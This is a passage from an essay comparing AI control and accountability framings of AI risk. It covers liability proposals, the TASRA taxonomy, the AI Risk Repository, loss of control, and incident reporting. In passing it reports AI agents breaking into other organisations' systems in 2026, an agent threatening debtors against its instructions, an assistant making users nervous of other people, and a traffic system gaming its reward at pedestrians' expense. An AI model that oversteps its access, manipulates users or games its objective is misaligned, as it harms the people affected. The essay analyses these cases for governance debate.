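2. American law treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.
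3. Developing these systems fits that description. Experts and company executives have themselves warned of catastrophe, and only a handful of companies can afford to do it.
4. Developers should therefore pay for the harm even if they were careful.

The institute suggested drawing the line at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. For models above a lower threshold, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it proved otherwise. Victims could also recover the whole sum from any one company in the supply chain, and that company would have to recover the others' shares. Victims would then not have to deal with Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

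Under this argument, a developer's claim that nobody could have controlled its system is a reason to make the developer pay, which is the opposite of what critics expect. The argument's weakest step is the claim about common use, since a developer could argue that millions of people use its models even if few companies train them.

Critics can point out that blaming builders for a future catastrophe does little for someone refused a flat today because of an algorithm. That is a fair complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book is about extinction, but it applies less to the Future of Life Institute, which also wanted liability for deepfakes and legal protection for whistleblowers.

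### Sorting risks by who caused them

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, subtitled his 2019 book *Human Compatible* "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control". Yet when he and his colleague Andrew Critch classified the ways AI could harm a whole society, they sorted them by what people did. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) asks a series of questions about a technology's creators. A "yes" leads to the next question, and a "no" gives the type of risk.

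| Question about the creators | Type of risk if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | Many firms' trading programs interact and crash the stock market, as in 2010 |
| Did they expect it to have a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected | A company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks |
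| Did they expect a substantial risk? | Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that users rely on it more when it makes them nervous of other people |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference | Managers keep a profitable system although staff warn that it harms users |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build an AI system to attack people |

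If the answer is "yes" every time, the risk is state weaponisation.

Critch and Russell wrote that most research on such dangers had focused too narrowly on a single misaligned system. Their scheme still includes misalignment, as when the email assistant learned something its makers never wanted. But nobody can classify a case without finding out what people knew. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this, although it was too small to count as harm to a whole society. It looks like the "lab leak" that Critch and Russell mention under harms that were bigger than expected. If OpenAI's managers had understood the warnings in May and June and carried on anyway, it would look more like wilful indifference.

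Their story about wilful indifference also shows why accountability can depend on technical research. A company's automated testing system learns to make users cause problems for each other that only the company's products can solve. An outside auditor investigates but finds no fault because they can't tell what the system is doing, so the company carries on. The users would have had a better chance of being protected if someone had known how to explain the system.

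In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) later warned safety researchers that no technical field, including alignment, is so certain to help humanity that people working in it can ignore corporate ethics and geopolitics.

A much larger survey suggests that other writers attribute AI risks to AI systems and people about equally. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published classifications. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The compilers attributed 42% of them to a decision or action by an AI system and 38% to one by humans (they give 37% elsewhere). The other 21% had both causes or a cause that the original document left unclear.

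These figures describe what people write about, not how often harm happens or how bad it is. Slattery and colleagues also admit that assigning each risk to either humans or AI is a simplification, since many risks arise from the two interacting. For example, they describe misaligned behaviour as something people may introduce during design.

The labels matter because Slattery and colleagues suggest different remedies for each. They write that regulators might address the risks labelled human through training requirements and those labelled AI through technical standards. Critics could fairly object that treating a risk as a technical problem might then obscure a company's decision to skip a safety test.

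### Budgets and expert advice

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science*. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises them as arguing that a mainly technical agenda can't settle how AI companies should be accountable. They wanted researchers to study AI systems together with the institutions and people around them. This view is compatible with AI systems being agents, but it implies that explaining a machine perfectly may matter less than studying the institutions and people around it.

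If questions about AI agency and human accountability compete, the most obvious thing they compete for is money. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a complaint from AI ethics researchers that work on extinction draws money and talent away from work on current harms. Some people on the other side dispute that there is an imbalance. The grants of 2023 give the complaint little support, but total spending may be the wrong measure.

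At a 2023 Stanford workshop for AI safety and ethics researchers, Shazeda Ahmed described how the AI safety community recruits and keeps its members through online forums, career advice, prize competitions, and research jobs at AI companies and non-profits. A talented student may choose a subject because someone offers a mentor and a salary, regardless of the total spending on each subject. But Ahmed also thought ethics researchers could learn from this example, according to Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. So competition for recruits need not result in one side taking money from the other.

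Competition over expertise is harder to avoid. Officials who worry that a machine might escape will want advice from people who build such machines, and most of them work for AI companies. But when the worry is that companies don't answer for harm, those companies are under investigation and shouldn't be the main advisers. Officials then need people who know how organisations fail, such as accident investigators, and people who know the harm at first hand, such as nurses and tenants. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the expertise needed to prevent harm often lies outside the firms that develop the models.

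OpenAI put limits on METR's investigation that studying agents did not require. But if the public thinks of a break-in as a technical puzzle, it is less likely to notice that no independent investigator has interviewed the managers.

Technical experts can also gain authority over questions that their expertise doesn't cover. Koçak and colleagues compared what Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio said about jobs on the Lex Fridman podcast. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people, and evidence could help settle that. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average still calls for government action, and knowing how to build a model gives nobody special authority on that question.

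Governments can ask for both kinds of advice. An official US advisory committee recommended that the US AI Safety Institute cover both the engineering of models and "broader societal concerns". But an institute has limited posts, and each anthropologist it hires fills a post that could have gone to an engineer. This competition for posts is the most convincing part of the rejoinder, because officials usually choose their advisers before anyone has weighed the evidence.

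### Losing control to a company

"Loss of control" usually means that people can no longer restrain an AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) instead define control as the ability to set plausibly achievable goals and then reliably achieve them. On this definition, one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, even if AI is nowhere near superintelligent.

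Suppose a company installs an AI system to run the traffic lights at a busy junction and rewards it for reducing delays to cars and buses. Traffic has to wait while pedestrians cross, so the system shortens the crossing time until nobody can get across on foot. The company is in control, because it wanted faster traffic and got it, but the pedestrians have lost control over whether they can cross the road. Giving the company even better control of its system would not help them.

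Some research on the control problem predicts this result. The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a person who cares about several things but can give a machine a goal that includes only some of them. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps pursuing this goal will eventually make things worse for the person, without limit, by taking resources from whatever the goal leaves out.

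At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell interpreted the same proof politically, replacing one person who cares about several things with several people who each care about one. On this reading, anyone the designers leave out will end up worse off than before. Audience members pointed out that this might not hold if the things people care about depend on each other. For example, if frustrated pedestrians start walking out between the cars, the traffic slows down and the system has a reason to let them cross.

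A safety researcher would say that the company gave its system the wrong goal, and a critic would say that the company never consulted the pedestrians. Both are describing the same mistake, but they may fix it differently, because an engineer can add pedestrians to the formula without giving them any say in what the formula is for. Marie-Therese Png told the workshop that poorer countries supply cheap labour for AI but have little part in assessing its risks. She wanted the people affected to share in governing AI, but warned that including them could leave deeper injustices in place.

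### What each remedy would fix

A typical remedy from the control side is to train agents to stop when they can't finish a task within the rules. In the debt collector case, this would, if it worked, protect debtors from an agent that breaks its instructions, whether or not the managers had been careful, but it wouldn't protect them if the managers had ordered the agent to threaten them.

One accountability remedy is to give debtors' representatives a say in whether and how a company may use such an agent. They could demand to see its instructions, which would make it much harder for the company to order it to threaten debtors. They could also ask whether anyone had tested it. But they could not discover a flaw that months of careful testing had missed.

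Incident reporting could help in all three versions, because investigators could learn both what the agent did and what the managers decided. The Future of Life Institute proposed something close to this in 2024. Under its proposal, developers of the most powerful models would have to give a national centre documents about the decisions they made while building and releasing them. Such a centre might have helped in the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, because a report on the first break-in could have led the other company to check its own agents.

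Much depends on what counts as an incident. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. It would not count as an incident if an AI system threatened people on managers' orders or wrongly rejected someone's rental application. A law based on the critics' concerns would probably make companies report serious harm whether or not the system had followed instructions.

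Even rules for reporting mistakes can force a choice between learning from them and assigning blame. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Federal law also keeps the accident board's official reports out of lawsuits for damages. These protections encourage people to be frank with investigators, but they make it harder for a victim's family to prove fault. The family can still sue using other evidence. Laws on AI could similarly protect an engineer who reports a problem without protecting the company that ignored it.

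### Proposals for working together

One way to bring the two sides together is to borrow from ordinary risk management. A chemical company has to prevent a spill this week and also plan for the risk that its business becomes unworkable in 20 years. Its managers can plot both risks on a chart of likelihood against impact, then decide whether to tolerate each one, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Researchers could plot biased hiring software and a runaway AI system on the same chart.

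This would help people who disagree about probabilities, since they would have to say how likely they think each danger is. It would help less with the critics' main complaint, because the chart doesn't show who has to accept each risk. A company that transfers a risk to its users has managed it well from its own point of view. People who think the choice of risks is itself political may refuse to take part until they know who drew the chart.

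In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) propose a broader field of AI safety that continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. They worry that treating AI safety as mainly about extinction excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures. They reviewed 383 research papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that these addressed a wide range of practical problems. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as the mistakes a system makes when its data are mislabelled or unusual.

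The review shows that people can work on AI safety without believing in an AI catastrophe. But the search probably exaggerated how much of the field is about everyday reliability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers using words that began with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the standard word for systems that cope with noisy data. They did not search for "fairness" or "liability". They acknowledge that they also left out the online forums where many people discuss the control problem. A field could also expand to include much more technical work on reliability without anyone asking who decided to release a faulty system.

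*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, recommends a simpler rule, which is to judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary divisions between kinds of harm. A funder following this rule would compare a project on rogue agents with one on benefit claims by how much harm each would prevent, but would still have to decide whose harm matters most.

Bristow and colleagues find that one real difference beneath the stereotypes is whom each group would protect first. People who focus on alignment tend to want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while people who focus on ethics tend to prioritize those who already bear the heaviest burdens. The two groups also disagree about how likely AI agents are to escape human control, though the break-ins of 2026 have made the idea harder to dismiss. They agree on a good deal of policy,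 including the need for strong regulation, and both think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously. They could campaign together for incident reporting now, though they would probably disagree about what counts as an incident.
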